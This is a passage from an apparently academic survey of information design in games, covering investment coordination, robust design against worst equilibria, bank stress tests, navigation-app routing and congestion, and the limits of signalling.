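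Full disclosure is always among the best policies when a single receiver shares the designer's aims, but with two firms a benevolent government may hide bad news to encourage investment or hide good news to prevent it. Both firms would approve of this in advance. When $z=2$, each expects a payoff of 1.55 under the policy that sometimes leads it into a losing investment, compared with 1.275 under full disclosure. Bergemann and Morris make this point for very large $z$, where the aims of the two governments converge, but the governments already choose the same policy once $z$ exceeds 1.

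Hiding information can still achieve less than giving orders. If $z=2$, a government that could command the firms would have them always invest, for a total of 3.55, and the best information policy achieves 87% of this benchmark. The share falls towards 77.5% as $z$ grows. When $z$ is 1 or less, the best information policy does as well as commanding the firms.

### Telling both firms the same thing, or different things

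When $\varepsilon$ is not zero, the government must also consider how often the two firms invest together. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, each firm is keener to invest when the other does, and economists call the investments strategic complements. If it is negative, they are strategic substitutes. Suppose again that the government wants to maximise the average number of firms that invest, and let $r_G$ and $r_B$ be the probabilities that both invest in each state. A firm obeys "invest" if

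$$p_B\le x\,p_G+\varepsilon\,(r_G+r_B).$$

For the small values of $\varepsilon$ considered here, the government does best to have both firms always invest in the good state. The condition then becomes $p_B\le x+\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,r_B$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, joint investment in the bad state makes firms more willing to obey, so the government wants as much of it as possible. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the government wants as little of it as possible.

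With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the government sets $r_B=p_B$, so that

$$p_B=\frac{x+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}=\frac{0.65}{0.9}\approx 0.722.$$

A public signal achieves this, because the firms always get the same advice. With $\varepsilon=-0.05$, the government sets $r_B=0$ and $p_B=x+\varepsilon=0.5$. In the bad state it tells only one firm to invest, chosen by a coin toss. The advice must be private, because a firm that saw the other's advice would realise the state was bad. The table gives the resulting probabilities in the bad state.

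| | Both invest | Only firm 1 | Only firm 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.1$, public signal | 0.722 | 0 | 0 | 0.278 |
| $\varepsilon=-0.05$, private signals | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All of these probabilities are non-negative, and each row sums to 1. Both policies leave a firm that hears "invest" indifferent between investing and not investing. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the firm earns 0.65 in the good state and loses 0.9 in the bad one, and $0.65=0.9\times0.722$. The government would get less investment if it chose the wrong kind of signal. With $\varepsilon=-0.05$, a public signal would lower $p_B$ from 0.5 to 0.476. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, private signals that made the firms invest together as rarely as possible would lower it from 0.722 to 0.688.

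The published solution for negative $\varepsilon$ contains a slip. It gives the probability that neither firm invests in the bad state as $1-2x-2\varepsilon$, under the assumption that $|\varepsilon|\le x-\tfrac12$. This is non-negative only if $x+\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$, which here means that $\varepsilon$ is $-0.05$ or lower. For $\varepsilon=-0.02$, the formula gives a probability of $-0.06$. When $x+\varepsilon$ is above one half, the government wants each firm to invest more than half the time in the bad state, so both must sometimes invest together. The smallest possible probability of this is $r_B=2p_B-1$, and substituting it gives $p_B=x/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=-0.02$, each firm invests with probability 0.529 in the bad state. Both invest 5.8% of the time, and exactly one invests the rest of the time. The conclusion that private signals are best still holds.

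This government makes the firms' investments coincide or differ only because that makes the firms more willing to obey. Bergemann and Morris call this an instrumental reason. A government can also have an intrinsic reason, such as wanting at least one firm to invest, perhaps because one new factory is enough. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it can tell both firms to invest in the good state and one firm, chosen at random, to invest in the bad state. A firm told to invest expects to gain 0.1 by obeying, so at least one firm always invests. In the same game, the government that cares about the number of firms investing would use a public signal, and neither firm would invest in 28% of bad states.

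In Bergemann and Morris's comparison, a bank run resembles the case of positive $\varepsilon$, because depositors are keener to stay if others do. A regulator acting in depositors' joint interest therefore does best with public signals. Competition between producers resembles the case of negative $\varepsilon$. A designer maximising an industry's total profit has to help firms match their output to demand, but each firm would rather produce more when its rivals produce less. For some parameters, the best compromise is to give each firm its own noisy signal of demand, with errors independent across firms. This designer is benevolent only to the producers, since its objective leaves out their customers.

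### When the firms expect the worst of each other

The public signal for $\varepsilon=0.1$ works only if each firm expects the other to follow it. A firm that hears "invest" believes that the state is good with probability 0.58. Its expected payoff from investing is exactly zero if it expects the other firm to invest, and $-0.1$ if it expects the other not to. Ignoring the signal is therefore also an equilibrium, in which neither firm ever invests. The government then gets no investing firms instead of the average of 1.72 it expected. Full disclosure would have given it an average of 1, because investing is profitable in the good state whatever the other firm does.

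The solutions so far assume that players settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best. With a single receiver such as the judge, this matters only when the receiver is indifferent, and slightly stronger evidence would remove the indifference. With two firms, a slight change is not enough to ensure investment, because each firm's choice depends on the other's. If the government sent "invest" in 70% of bad states instead of 72.2%, both firms would strictly gain by investing together, but neither would want to invest alone. With a public signal, the government must cut the figure to just under 55% before each firm gains by investing whatever the other does.

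In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva show how to analyse a designer that expects the players to choose the equilibrium it likes least. They extend the concavification method to several players by using distributions of players' beliefs, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. They use this method to find an optimal information structure for an investment game under the same pessimistic assumption.

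Private messages can do better than the 55% limit on public ones. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, give a general method. In the game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it works as follows:

1. In 37% of bad states, the government tells both firms not to invest.
2. In all other cases, it draws a whole number $m$ from 0 upwards, spreading the probability very thinly over a long range. It picks one firm at random and sends it the number $m+1$, and sends the other firm $m+2$.
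3. In a small share of good states, it makes an exception and sends both firms the number 1.

A firm that receives the number 1 is almost certain that this is the exception, because any particular number is very unlikely otherwise. It therefore believes that the state is good, and invests whatever it expects the other firm to do. A firm that receives the number 2 knows that the other has either 1 or 3, with roughly equal probability. Since a firm with the number 1 invests, the firm with the number 2 gets the extra 0.1 about half the time, even if a firm with the number 3 would not invest. Investing then earns it an average of 0.6 in the good state and loses it 0.95 in the bad one. Since $0.6-0.95\times0.63$ is slightly above zero, it invests. A firm with the number 3 can therefore expect a firm with the number 2 to invest, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number. In the only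 equilibrium, every firm with a number invests.

With this method, the government can bring $p_B$ as close as it likes to $0.6/0.95\approx0.632$, but it cannot reach that limit because firms would then be indifferent. The next table gives the average number of investing firms under each policy.

| Policy, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1 | 1 |
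| Public signal, $p_B=0.722$ | 1.72 | 0 |
| Public signal, $p_B$ just under 0.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Numbered private messages, $p_B$ just under 0.632 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

So the advice to use public signals when actions are complements holds only if the designer trusts the firms to coordinate. A designer that doesn't trust them does better with private signals, even though it wants both firms to do the same thing. The firms also do better, earning a total of about 0.08 from their investments under the numbered messages and nothing under the policy that relies on coordination.

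### Lining players up

The general condition behind this scheme is sequential obedience. There must be an order of the players, perhaps a random one, in which each strictly gains by acting when only those earlier in the order act. The players receive their messages at the same time, and the order exists only in what the messages lead them to believe. For games with two actions in which each player gains more by acting when others do, Morris and colleagues prove that any outcome of the worst equilibrium must satisfy sequential obedience as well as ordinary obedience. Conversely, with minor qualifications, any outcome that satisfies both is the worst equilibrium outcome under some information structure. They assume that in at least one state, acting is best for every player regardless of what the others do, since otherwise the chain could not start.

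In an example from Morris and colleagues, investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. A firm that invests earns 3 if the other also invests, plus 9 if the state is good. A designer that expects the firms to play its preferred equilibrium has the lower-cost firm always invest, and has the other invest in every good state and four fifths of bad ones, for an average of 1.9 investing firms. A designer that expects the worst equilibrium has both firms invest in every good state and half of bad ones, for an average of 1.5. It never has one firm invest alone, even though their costs differ, because each firm's investment makes the other more willing to invest and the designer needs to make full use of this effect. They prove that having either every player invest or none is optimal when the players' payoffs are not too different and the designer has no preference for partial participation.

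A very unlikely good state can be enough to start a chain. In another of Bergemann and Morris's examples, investing together pays each firm $x$ in either state, while a firm that invests alone gets $x$ in the good state and $-1$ in the bad one. The good state has a probability of 1%, and only firm 1 knows the state. If $x=0.55$ and the firms play the worst equilibrium, a public signal can make both invest with a probability of up to 1.55%, while private messages can raise this to about 2.2%. If $x$ is above 1, private messages can make both firms always invest. The chain can then continue indefinitely, because a firm that thinks the other is equally likely to invest or hold back expects to gain by investing even in the bad state.

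Numbered messages give a firm more information than the single word "invest" would, so the revelation principle fails here. If the government replaced every number with "invest", it would again be an equilibrium for neither firm to invest. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows how general this failure is. It covers every designer that values an information structure by its whole set of equilibria, using any continuous rule that gives a value between the best and the worst. When there is a hidden state, only a designer that counts on the best equilibrium can restrict itself to recommendations in every game without losing anything.

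Whitmeyer's proof uses a game in which each of two players has a target action and a hidden role. A player in the first role wants to choose their target whatever the other player does, while a player in the second role wants to choose it only if the other player also chooses theirs. If the designer recommends the targets and says nothing about roles, there is also an equilibrium in which both players do the opposite. If the designer reveals the roles as well, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose their targets. In games without a hidden state, such as Myerson's, recommendations are also enough for a designer that expects the players to choose the equilibrium that is worst for it. The players can always ignore its messages and play an equilibrium of the original game, so the designer can guarantee itself no more than its payoff from the worst of those equilibria.

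*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* calculates how much a designer can lose by assuming that people will follow its recommendations. In its vaccination example, three people each gain more from a vaccine if the others have it too. In the favourable state, vaccination is worthwhile even for someone who gets it alone, while in the unfavourable state it is never worthwhile. The two states are equally likely, and the designer values full vaccination at 12 in the favourable state and 6 in the unfavourable one. These numbers measure the benefit of coverage, not the sum of the three people's payoffs. If the designer assumes people will comply, it recommends vaccination in both states and expects 9. But this recommendation carries no information about the state, so a person who expects the others to refuse will refuse as well, and the designer gets 0.

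Under the paper's robust policy, everyone vaccinates in the favourable state and 68.4% of the time in the unfavourable state, which gives the designer a payoff of 8.05. People are indifferent at exactly 68.4%, so the designer must stay slightly below it. Sending the same recommendation publicly would again yield 0 in the worst equilibrium, while full disclosure would yield 6.

The paper also gives a rule for problems with many states. For each state, the designer adds up what the players would gain or lose by joining one after another, and divides the sum by the value it places on everyone joining. It then ranks the states by this ratio and has everyone join in the highest-ranked states, moving down the list until the players' total gains and losses balance. The rule takes little computing even with many players. In an example of technology adoption, where readiness for the technology ranges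 from 0.01 to 1, a trusting designer would recommend adoption whenever readiness exceeded 0.28, while the robust policy recommends it only from about 0.56.

### Stress tests for banks

Regulators who fear a bank run have good reason to plan for the worst equilibrium. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a regulator that tests a bank in front of many investors, each of whom has private information about the bank. The bank's strength is $\theta$, and it survives if the share of investors who lend to it exceeds $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0 or less, it fails whatever they do, and if $\theta$ is above 1, it survives whatever they do. In between, its survival depends on how many of them lend. A regulator that trusted investors to coordinate on lending would pass every bank with $\theta$ above 0.

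Inostroza and Pavan's regulator makes only public announcements, so it can't send numbered messages. The investors' private information serves the same purpose. After a "pass", some investors are confident enough to lend whatever the others do, and less confident investors lend because they expect the confident ones to. Revealing $\theta$ exactly would break this chain of reasoning. If everyone knew that $\theta$ was 0.5, everyone would know that a run would make the bank fail, so a run would be an equilibrium.

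The best test still leaves no doubt about what investors will do. Inostroza and Pavan show that the regulator can add to any test an announcement of whether the bank would survive the worst-case response to that test. Everybody lends if the answer is yes, and nobody does if it is no. A yes rules out only cases in which lending would have lost money and leaves the relative likelihood of the remaining cases unchanged, so it can only make investors more willing to lend. The probability of failure stays the same, no investor is worse off, and some are better off. In this model, the regulator gains by leaving investors unsure about the bank, but not by leaving them unsure about one another's behaviour.

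A pass or fail announcement is enough if investors who start out more optimistic remain so after any announcement. Otherwise the regulator may want to say more. In one example, $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-1$ and 2, and lending costs 0.52 and returns 1 if the bank survives. If the regulator passes every bank with $\theta$ above 0, an investor who expects a run thinks a passed bank has a 50% chance of being strong enough to survive it. That is less than the 52% needed to justify lending, so the run is an equilibrium.

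The regulator can prevent it by also disclosing whether the bank's strength, $\theta$, is close to 1 (between 5/6 and 7/6) or further away. Each investor has one of two private signals, high or low. When $\theta$ is far from 1, investors with the high signal put the chance that the bank could survive a run at 8/15, or about 53%, so they lend. When $\theta$ is close to 1, investors with the low signal put that chance at two thirds, so they lend. Either group is large enough to persuade the other to lend too.

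The best test may also pass a weak bank and fail a stronger one, because an irregular rule makes it harder for investors to work out how strong a passing bank is. Inostroza and Pavan find that this can help a regulator that wants to save as many banks as possible, whatever their strength. If the regulator puts enough extra weight on saving stronger banks, it can be best to simply pass every bank above a cutoff.

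### Bad equilibria and bad information

A designer that plans for the worst equilibrium differs from a mediator that chooses the worst information, because the designer still chooses information that protects it from the players' pessimism. In the investment game with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $z=2$, total welfare under each combination is as follows.

| Information | Equilibrium | Total welfare | Share of benchmark |
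|---|---|---|---|
| Best for total welfare | Best | 3.44 | 0.92 |
| Best for total welfare | Worst | 3.34 | 0.89 |
| Worst for total welfare | Either | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark is 3.75, which the firms would get if someone could order them always to invest. The benevolent government uses the public signal if it trusts the firms and the numbered messages if it doesn't. The firms' pessimism reduces their payoff by about 3% of the benchmark. The malicious mediator tells the firms nothing. Without information, a firm loses 0.125 on average by investing even if the other invests too, so neither invests and they get none of the benchmark payoff.

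Pessimism about which equilibrium the firms will play affects a benevolent government only when it withholds information. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $z=0.5$, its best policy is full disclosure. Each firm then has a single best action in each state whatever the other does, so there is only one equilibrium.

If $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.3 while $z$ stays at 2, saying nothing allows two extreme equilibria. In one, both firms always invest and total welfare is 4.15, the most that anyone could achieve even by giving orders. In the other, neither firm ever invests and total welfare is 0. A trusting government and a malicious mediator could therefore both say nothing, the government hoping for the first equilibrium and the mediator for the second. A cautious government would send numbered messages, which guarantee total welfare of just under 3.92. A malicious mediator worried that the firms might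 coordinate well could run a chain in the other direction, starting with firms that are almost certain the state is bad. A firm that thinks the other equally likely to invest or hold back expects to lose 0.075 by investing, so this chain leaves not investing as the only equilibrium.

Bergemann and Morris describe work by Gabriel Carroll on this last kind of problem, in which the information is as bad as possible but the players play the best equilibrium. A buyer and a seller each know what an object is worth to them, and Carroll asks what further information would most reduce their gains from trade. If they played the worst equilibrium, the answer would be trivial, because both refusing to trade is always an equilibrium. Carroll's assumption avoids this and isolates the harm from information. The lowest total welfare over all Bayes correlated equilibria combines the harm from information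 with the harm from playing a bad equilibrium, since that set includes every equilibrium under every information structure.

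## Drivers choosing between two roads

A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone else on it, but has no reason to consider this when picking a route. This is an example of a congestion game, in which an option gets worse as more players choose it. The designer here could be a navigation service.

Suppose a large number of drivers, whose total is set to 1, travel between the same two towns. Road B always costs a driver 1. Road A costs $x+\theta$, where $x$ is the share of drivers who take it and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 (a clear day) or 1 (a day with roadworks). In this section, total welfare counts only the drivers' travel costs, so a benevolent mediator wants to minimise total cost and a malicious one wants to maximise it.

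Under full disclosure, everyone takes road A on clear days, and crowding raises its cost to 1. On days with roadworks, everyone takes road B, which also costs 1. Under no disclosure, road A costs $x+\tfrac12$ on average, so half the drivers take it and every driver's expected cost is again 1. No other public signal lowers this cost. If drivers learn that the probability of roadworks is $\mu$, they fill road A until $x=1-\mu$, where its expected cost equals that of road B.

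A planner who could assign drivers to roads would send half to each road on a clear day. Travel time would be 1/2 for each driver on road A and 1 for each driver on road B, for a total of 0.75. With roadworks, the planner would send everyone to road B, for a total of 1. The benchmark is the average of these two totals, 0.875.

### What drivers will obey

Now let the designer send private recommendations. It sends a randomly chosen share $p$ of drivers to road A on clear days and a share $q$ on days with roadworks. A driver who hears "A" weighs the two kinds of day in the ratio $p$ to $q$, and obeys if

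$$p\cdot p+q(1+q)\le p+q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p^2+q^2\le p.$$

A driver who hears "B" weighs them in the ratio $1-p$ to $1-q$, and obeys if

$$(1-p)+(1-q)\le(1-p)p+(1-q)(1+q),\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2p+q-p^2-q^2\ge1.$$

If everyone obeys, the total cost is

$$\tfrac12\big[p^2+(1-p)\big]+\tfrac12\big[q(1+q)+(1-q)\big]=1+\frac{p^2+q^2-p}{2}.$$

The benchmark plan, $p=\tfrac12$ and $q=0$, fails the second condition. A driver told to take road B would put the chance of a clear day at one third, expect road A to cost only 5/6, and take road A instead.

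The two obedience conditions are easier to see on a graph of $q$ against $p$. They become

$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2+q^2\le\tfrac14\qquad\text{and}\qquad(p-1)^2+\big(q-\tfrac12\big)^2\le\tfrac14,$$

so the plans that drivers will obey fill the lens where two discs overlap. The tips of the lens are full disclosure, at $(1,0)$, and no disclosure, at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The total cost equals 0.875 plus half the squared distance from the benchmark plan at $(\tfrac12,0)$.

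The best obedient plan is the point of the lens nearest the benchmark, $p\approx0.65$ and $q\approx0.15$. Its cost is 0.896, so it achieves 83% of the saving that would be possible if the mediator could give orders. On days with roadworks, the plan sends 15% of drivers to road A, where their travel cost is 1.15 instead of 1. The mediator accepts this waste because the extra traffic makes road A less tempting to the drivers who are told to take road B.

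### What each designer chooses

A malicious mediator cannot raise the total cost above 1, because any driver can ignore the advice and always take road B. Full disclosure already gives a total cost of 1, so it is no better for drivers than a malicious mediator.

Now suppose the designer is a sender that earns money for each car on road A, perhaps from roadside advertising. It chooses $p\approx0.85$ and $q\approx0.35$, which raises average traffic on road A from 0.50 to 0.60. Drivers who hear "A" are indifferent between the roads, like the judge when she convicts, and the total cost is 1. The sender needs private signals for this, since average traffic on road A is 0.50 under every public signal.

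| Designer's aim | $p$ | $q$ | Average traffic on A | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.896 |
| Fewest cars on A | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.896 |
| Most cars on A | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Highest total cost, by full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Highest total cost, by no disclosure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Benchmark, by orders | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

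The second row describes a sender that earns money from cars on road B. It chooses the same plan as the benevolent mediator, even though it doesn't care about drivers. Any driver could take road A at an average cost of that road's average traffic plus one half, so the total cost can't exceed that sum. The sender lowers this upper bound by keeping cars off road A. Authorities can have similar aims. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) studies an authority that uses information to regulate the flows on two parallel routes, one of which is prone to incidents.

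Relative to the benchmark, the price of anarchy over all obedient plans is $1/0.875\approx1.14$, and the price of stability is about 1.02. Bad equilibria are less of a risk for the designer here than in the investment game, because if too many drivers ignored the advice and took road A, it would slow down and drivers would return to road B. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) prove that in congestion games with a convex potential, such as this one, a designer can choose information so that the only equilibrium is the one it wants.

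### When advice is as good as orders

In some networks, advising drivers which road to take can achieve as much as ordering them. Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2017), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, give an example in which one road costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of traffic. The other road costs $\tfrac13+2s$, where $s$ is the share of drivers on it. When the uncertain road costs 0, total cost is lowest if everyone takes it. When it costs 1, total cost is lowest if a sixth of drivers take the other road, but under full disclosure a third do. The average cost is 1/2 under full disclosure or any other public signal, compared with 17/36 (about 0.47) at the optimum.

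A mediator can reach the optimum by recommending the crowded road to a random sixth of drivers on bad days and to nobody on good days. A driver sent to the crowded road knows that the day is bad, so the cost is 2/3 there and 1 on the uncertain road. A driver sent to the uncertain road puts the chance of a bad day at 5/11, which gives an expected cost of 0.45 there and 0.48 on the crowded road. Both drivers therefore do best by following the recommendation.

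The mediator could also reach the optimum in the two-road example if roadworks added 1.25 to the cost of road A instead of 1. Drivers told to take road B would then expect road A to cost exactly 1 under the benchmark plan, so they would obey. *Information Design in Bayesian Routing Games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) finds more generally that the optimum is easier to reach when the uncertain part of travel times varies more. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis likewise find that private recommendations achieve efficiency when the uncertainty is large relative to the expected difference between the roads.

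Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, extend the analysis beyond parallel roads. They require the planner to be fair, meaning that drivers making the same trip have the same chance of receiving each message. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for reaching the optimum when travel times rise linearly with traffic and traffic counts on every road would reveal how many drivers took each route. They find these conditions hard to interpret, so they also derive simpler sufficient ones, which become more restrictive as networks become more general.

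Advice achieves much less in the network that Das and colleagues consider next. Drivers can take either of two outer routes, each with one road whose travel time is always 1 and one whose travel time is $\omega$ times its traffic. A bridge that takes no time to cross lets them combine the two traffic-dependent roads and avoid both fixed-time roads. The state $\omega$ is 1 or 1.75 with equal probability. The average travel time is 1.69 at the optimum, where nobody uses the bridge, and 2 under every public signal. The best private recommendations reduce it to 1.90, which closes only about 30% of the gap.

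By the paper's figures, this plan lowers the average cost to 1.72 when $\omega=1$ but raises it to 2.09 when $\omega=1.75$. Drivers gain on average over many trips, but they would have preferred full disclosure on trips when $\omega=1.75$. In the simpler example with one uncertain road, no driver is ever worse off than under full disclosure.

### Rival apps, second phones and tolls

A mediator that withholds information is vulnerable to competition. Suppose everyone in the two-road example follows the best plan, and a new app tells a handful of drivers what kind of day it is. Their travel time is 0.65 on clear days and 1 on other days. It averages 0.82, compared with 0.896 for everyone else. Every driver would like to switch to the new app, but if they all did, their travel time would always be 1. Das and colleagues warn that competition could push the industry to full disclosure in this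 way. They suggest that a stable group of firms might avoid this outcome, and that apps that rely on data from their users may be hard for newcomers to challenge.

A driver can also benefit from consulting the same app twice. If each phone receives its own random recommendation, a driver with two phones should take road A whenever either phone suggests it, for an average cost of 0.865. Das and colleagues doubt that this would be a large problem, because most passenger-miles in the United States are travelled by people driving alone. The app could also use location data to send the same advice to phones in the same vehicle.

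Drivers without the app raise the total cost less. Under the best plan, a driver who always takes road A has a cost of 0.896, the same as one who follows the advice. If up to 14.6% of drivers never receive a recommendation and always take road A, the mediator can keep traffic unchanged by sending fewer of its users there. Above that share, road A has too many cars during roadworks, and the total cost rises.

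The plan is more sensitive to what drivers believe. Drivers sent to road B are exactly indifferent between the roads, so they will disobey if they think clear days are even slightly more common than they are. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies planners whose beliefs differ from the drivers'. In the two-road example, the planner can guard against this disobedience by setting $p\approx0.675$ and $q\approx0.152$. Drivers then obey even if they put the chance of a clear day at 55%, and the total cost rises only from 0.896 to 0.902.

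A toll can achieve the benchmark, which advice cannot. If drivers know what kind of day it is and pay a toll of 1/2 to use road A, half of them take it on clear days and none do during roadworks. Their travel costs fall to 0.875, but their total cost including the toll is still 1 unless the revenue is returned to them.

In *Persuade or Price?*, Lu (2025) compared a charge with private recommendations in a laboratory version of the model by Das and colleagues. Groups of five chose between an uncertain option and a crowded one. Participants followed about three quarters of the recommendations, but when the uncertain option was bad, an average of 2.5 people per group chose the crowded one, rather than the intended two. The charge reduced crowding. Lu also notes that Google Maps gives all its users the same information. Giving all drivers the same information would leave the total cost at 1 in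 the two-road example, however accurate the information was.

In the example this holds as soon as drivers respond to the information, but real drivers may need time to adjust. In the laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information was counterproductive at first, but outcomes became more efficient than without information once users had adapted.

### When drivers discover new roads

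Navigation apps also tell drivers about roads they did not know existed. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) ask in *Informational Braess' Paradox* whether this information can hurt the drivers who receive it. The title refers to Dietrich Braess's 1968 discovery that a new road can lengthen everyone's journey. Telling all drivers about a road that none of them knew has the same effect as building it, but the paper also covers cases in which only some drivers learn of it.

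In one of their examples, 3,250 commuters and 1,000 visitors can take a bypass or drive through a town. Both groups know the bypass. The commuters also know the slow road into town and the north exit, while the visitors know the fast road into town and the south exit. The next table shows what happens when the commuters learn about the fast road, where $x$ is traffic in thousands.

| Road | Cost | Traffic before | Traffic after |
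|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | $x$ | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Slow road into town | $x+\tfrac34$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fast road into town | $\tfrac12x$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| North exit | $\tfrac43x$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| South exit | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At first, every driver has a travel time of 2.5. The commuters who go through town then switch to the fast road, which becomes so crowded that the visitors move to the bypass. Some commuters then leave the bypass and go through town, where the north exit fills up. In the new equilibrium, everyone's travel time is 2.75, including that of the commuters who learned about the road. None of them can gain by going back to the old route, because it now takes 2.75 too.

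Acemoglu and colleagues prove that whether drivers can lose by learning about another road depends on the shape of the network. A network is immune to this paradox if it consists of one or more sections placed end to end, and every route through a section uses at least one road that no other route through that section uses. In any other network, the paradox occurs for some travel times. Two parallel roads are immune, so drivers who knew only road B could not lose by learning about road A. The network in the town example is not immune, because the route from the fast road to the north exit has no road of its own. Few real networks are immune, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that route guidance may make traffic worse.

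If only one group of drivers lacks complete knowledge and then learns about every road, the paradox can occur in fewer networks, and only if two routes can use the same road in opposite directions. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that differences in which roads drivers know do not increase the worst-case inefficiency of the equilibrium.

### How much better than full disclosure?

Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection to the Price of Anarchy*, ask how much a benevolent designer can gain by choosing information carefully. They compare four classes of scheme, each allowing the designer more than the one before:

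1. full disclosure;
2. any public signal;
3. private recommendations that satisfy obedience;
4. private recommendations that players agree to follow, or refuse, before they see them.

They define the power of signalling between two classes as the lowest total cost achievable in the more restricted class divided by the lowest achievable in the less restricted one. They prove that this ratio is at most $r$ for any two of the classes, in any game where players have non-negative costs and the designer minimises the sum of those costs. Here $r$ is the highest price of anarchy among the games that the players could face if they knew the state.

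The proof is short. Let $\lambda(\theta)$ be the probability of state $\theta$, $C(\theta)$ the cost of the worst equilibrium when players know the state, and $C^*(\theta)$ the lowest cost that orders could achieve. For any scheme $\varphi$ with total cost $C(\varphi)$,

$$\text{cost of full disclosure}=\sum_\theta\lambda(\theta)\,C(\theta)\;\le\; r\sum_\theta\lambda(\theta)\,C^*(\theta)\;\le\; r\,C(\varphi).$$

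The first inequality follows from the definition of the price of anarchy, and the second holds because informing drivers can't do better than ordering them which road to take. Every class includes full disclosure, so the drivers' total cost under the best scheme in any class is at most $r$ times their total cost under the best scheme in a less restricted class.

In the two-road example, the price of anarchy is 4/3 on clear days and 1 during roadworks, so $r=\tfrac43$. The actual gain from private recommendations is $1/0.896\approx1.12$. Averaging over the two states instead of taking the worse one gives a tighter limit of $1/0.875\approx1.14$.

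Nachbar and Xu also show that the bound is tight. For every $r\ge1$ and every pair of classes, they construct a traffic network in which the price of anarchy is $r$ in every state and the power of signalling is also $r$. One of these networks shows how hiding information from everybody can help. Half the drivers start at a road whose cost equals the share of all drivers using it, and the other half start at a road with a fixed cost of 1. Two links lead from the second starting point to the first. One is free and the other costs 2, but drivers don't know which one is free. If the designer tells them, everyone takes the first road and the total cost is 1. If the designer reveals nothing, a link costs 1 on average, so drivers stay on their own road and the total cost is 0.75.

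In another network, drivers choose among three roads. One always costs 1. Of the other two, one costs the share of drivers who use it and the other costs 2, and drivers again don't know which is which. Every public signal leads to a total cost of 1. The designer can reduce this to 0.75 by telling a random half of the drivers which of the two uncertain roads is better and telling the rest nothing. The uninformed half take the road that costs 1, since either of the others would cost them 1.25 on average.

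The theorem bounds the gain over full disclosure, but no similar bound exists for the gain over no disclosure. Suppose a single player must choose among $n$ actions, one of which pays 1 while the others pay nothing. The price of anarchy is 1 because there are no other players. Yet full disclosure raises the player's expected payoff from $1/n$ to 1, a factor of $n$, which grows without limit.

The theorem also does not cover a sender that seeks its own payoff, which Nachbar and Xu leave open. The proof compares equilibrium costs with the lowest possible total cost, so it gives no limit on, for example, how many extra cars the sender can attract to road A. It also gives no limit on the harm a malicious mediator could do, though in the two-road example the fixed cost of road B limits that harm.

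### Computing the best plan

A little geometry is enough to find the best plan for two roads. In a larger network, the number of possible sets of recommendations grows exponentially with the number of drivers. With twenty drivers and three routes each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sets.

*Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) studies when a designer can still find the plan with the lowest total travel time. Its model has a finite number of drivers, who decide whether to follow the recommendations before seeing them, as if deciding whether to install an app. With two roads, this timing makes no difference, because a driver who ignores the recommendations and always takes road A departs from them only when told to take road B. With more roads, it gives the designer more freedom, because a driver cannot use one recommendation as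 a clue and disobey only that one.

They find that the answer depends on whether the drivers are interchangeable. If all drivers share the same start and destination, and the travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, an algorithm can find the best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The designer then needs to consider only how many drivers use each road. The algorithm repeatedly solves a much easier problem, which is to send a given number of drivers through a network with the least total travel time.

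If drivers have different starts or destinations, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. It remains NP-hard even if each driver uses only a single road and there is no hidden state, meaning that drivers know everything about the roads. The difficulty therefore comes from coordinating different drivers.

Public signals can be hard to optimise too. Nachbar and Xu cite a proof by Bhaskar and colleagues (2016) that covers networks where each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and travel times rise linearly with traffic. In these networks, it is NP-hard to find a public signal that guarantees a total travel time below 4/3 times the minimum by any fixed margin. Full disclosure already guarantees at most 4/3 times the minimum, because the price of anarchy in these networks is never higher than that. Unless P = NP, a designer limited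 to public signals and fast algorithms therefore cannot improve on the guarantee from full disclosure, although it may do better in particular networks.

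## Players sharing out sites or tasks: how far a mediator can move total welfare

Crowding can waste effort as well as time, as when ten volunteers turn up for a job that needs one. Fujii studies games of this kind in which the players' types are the only unknowns. There is no hidden state, such as the roadworks, so a mediator has no facts of its own to add.

In Fujii's volunteer example, a person's type is their availability or physical ability, which determines the tasks they can choose. A task is worth 1 if anybody does it, and the people who chose it share the credit equally. Fujii treats commuters choosing trains and wireless devices choosing base stations similarly. In this section, total welfare is the combined value of the tasks done. It equals the sum of the players' payoffs when they share all the credit, but can exceed that sum in some other games below.

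### Diminishing returns

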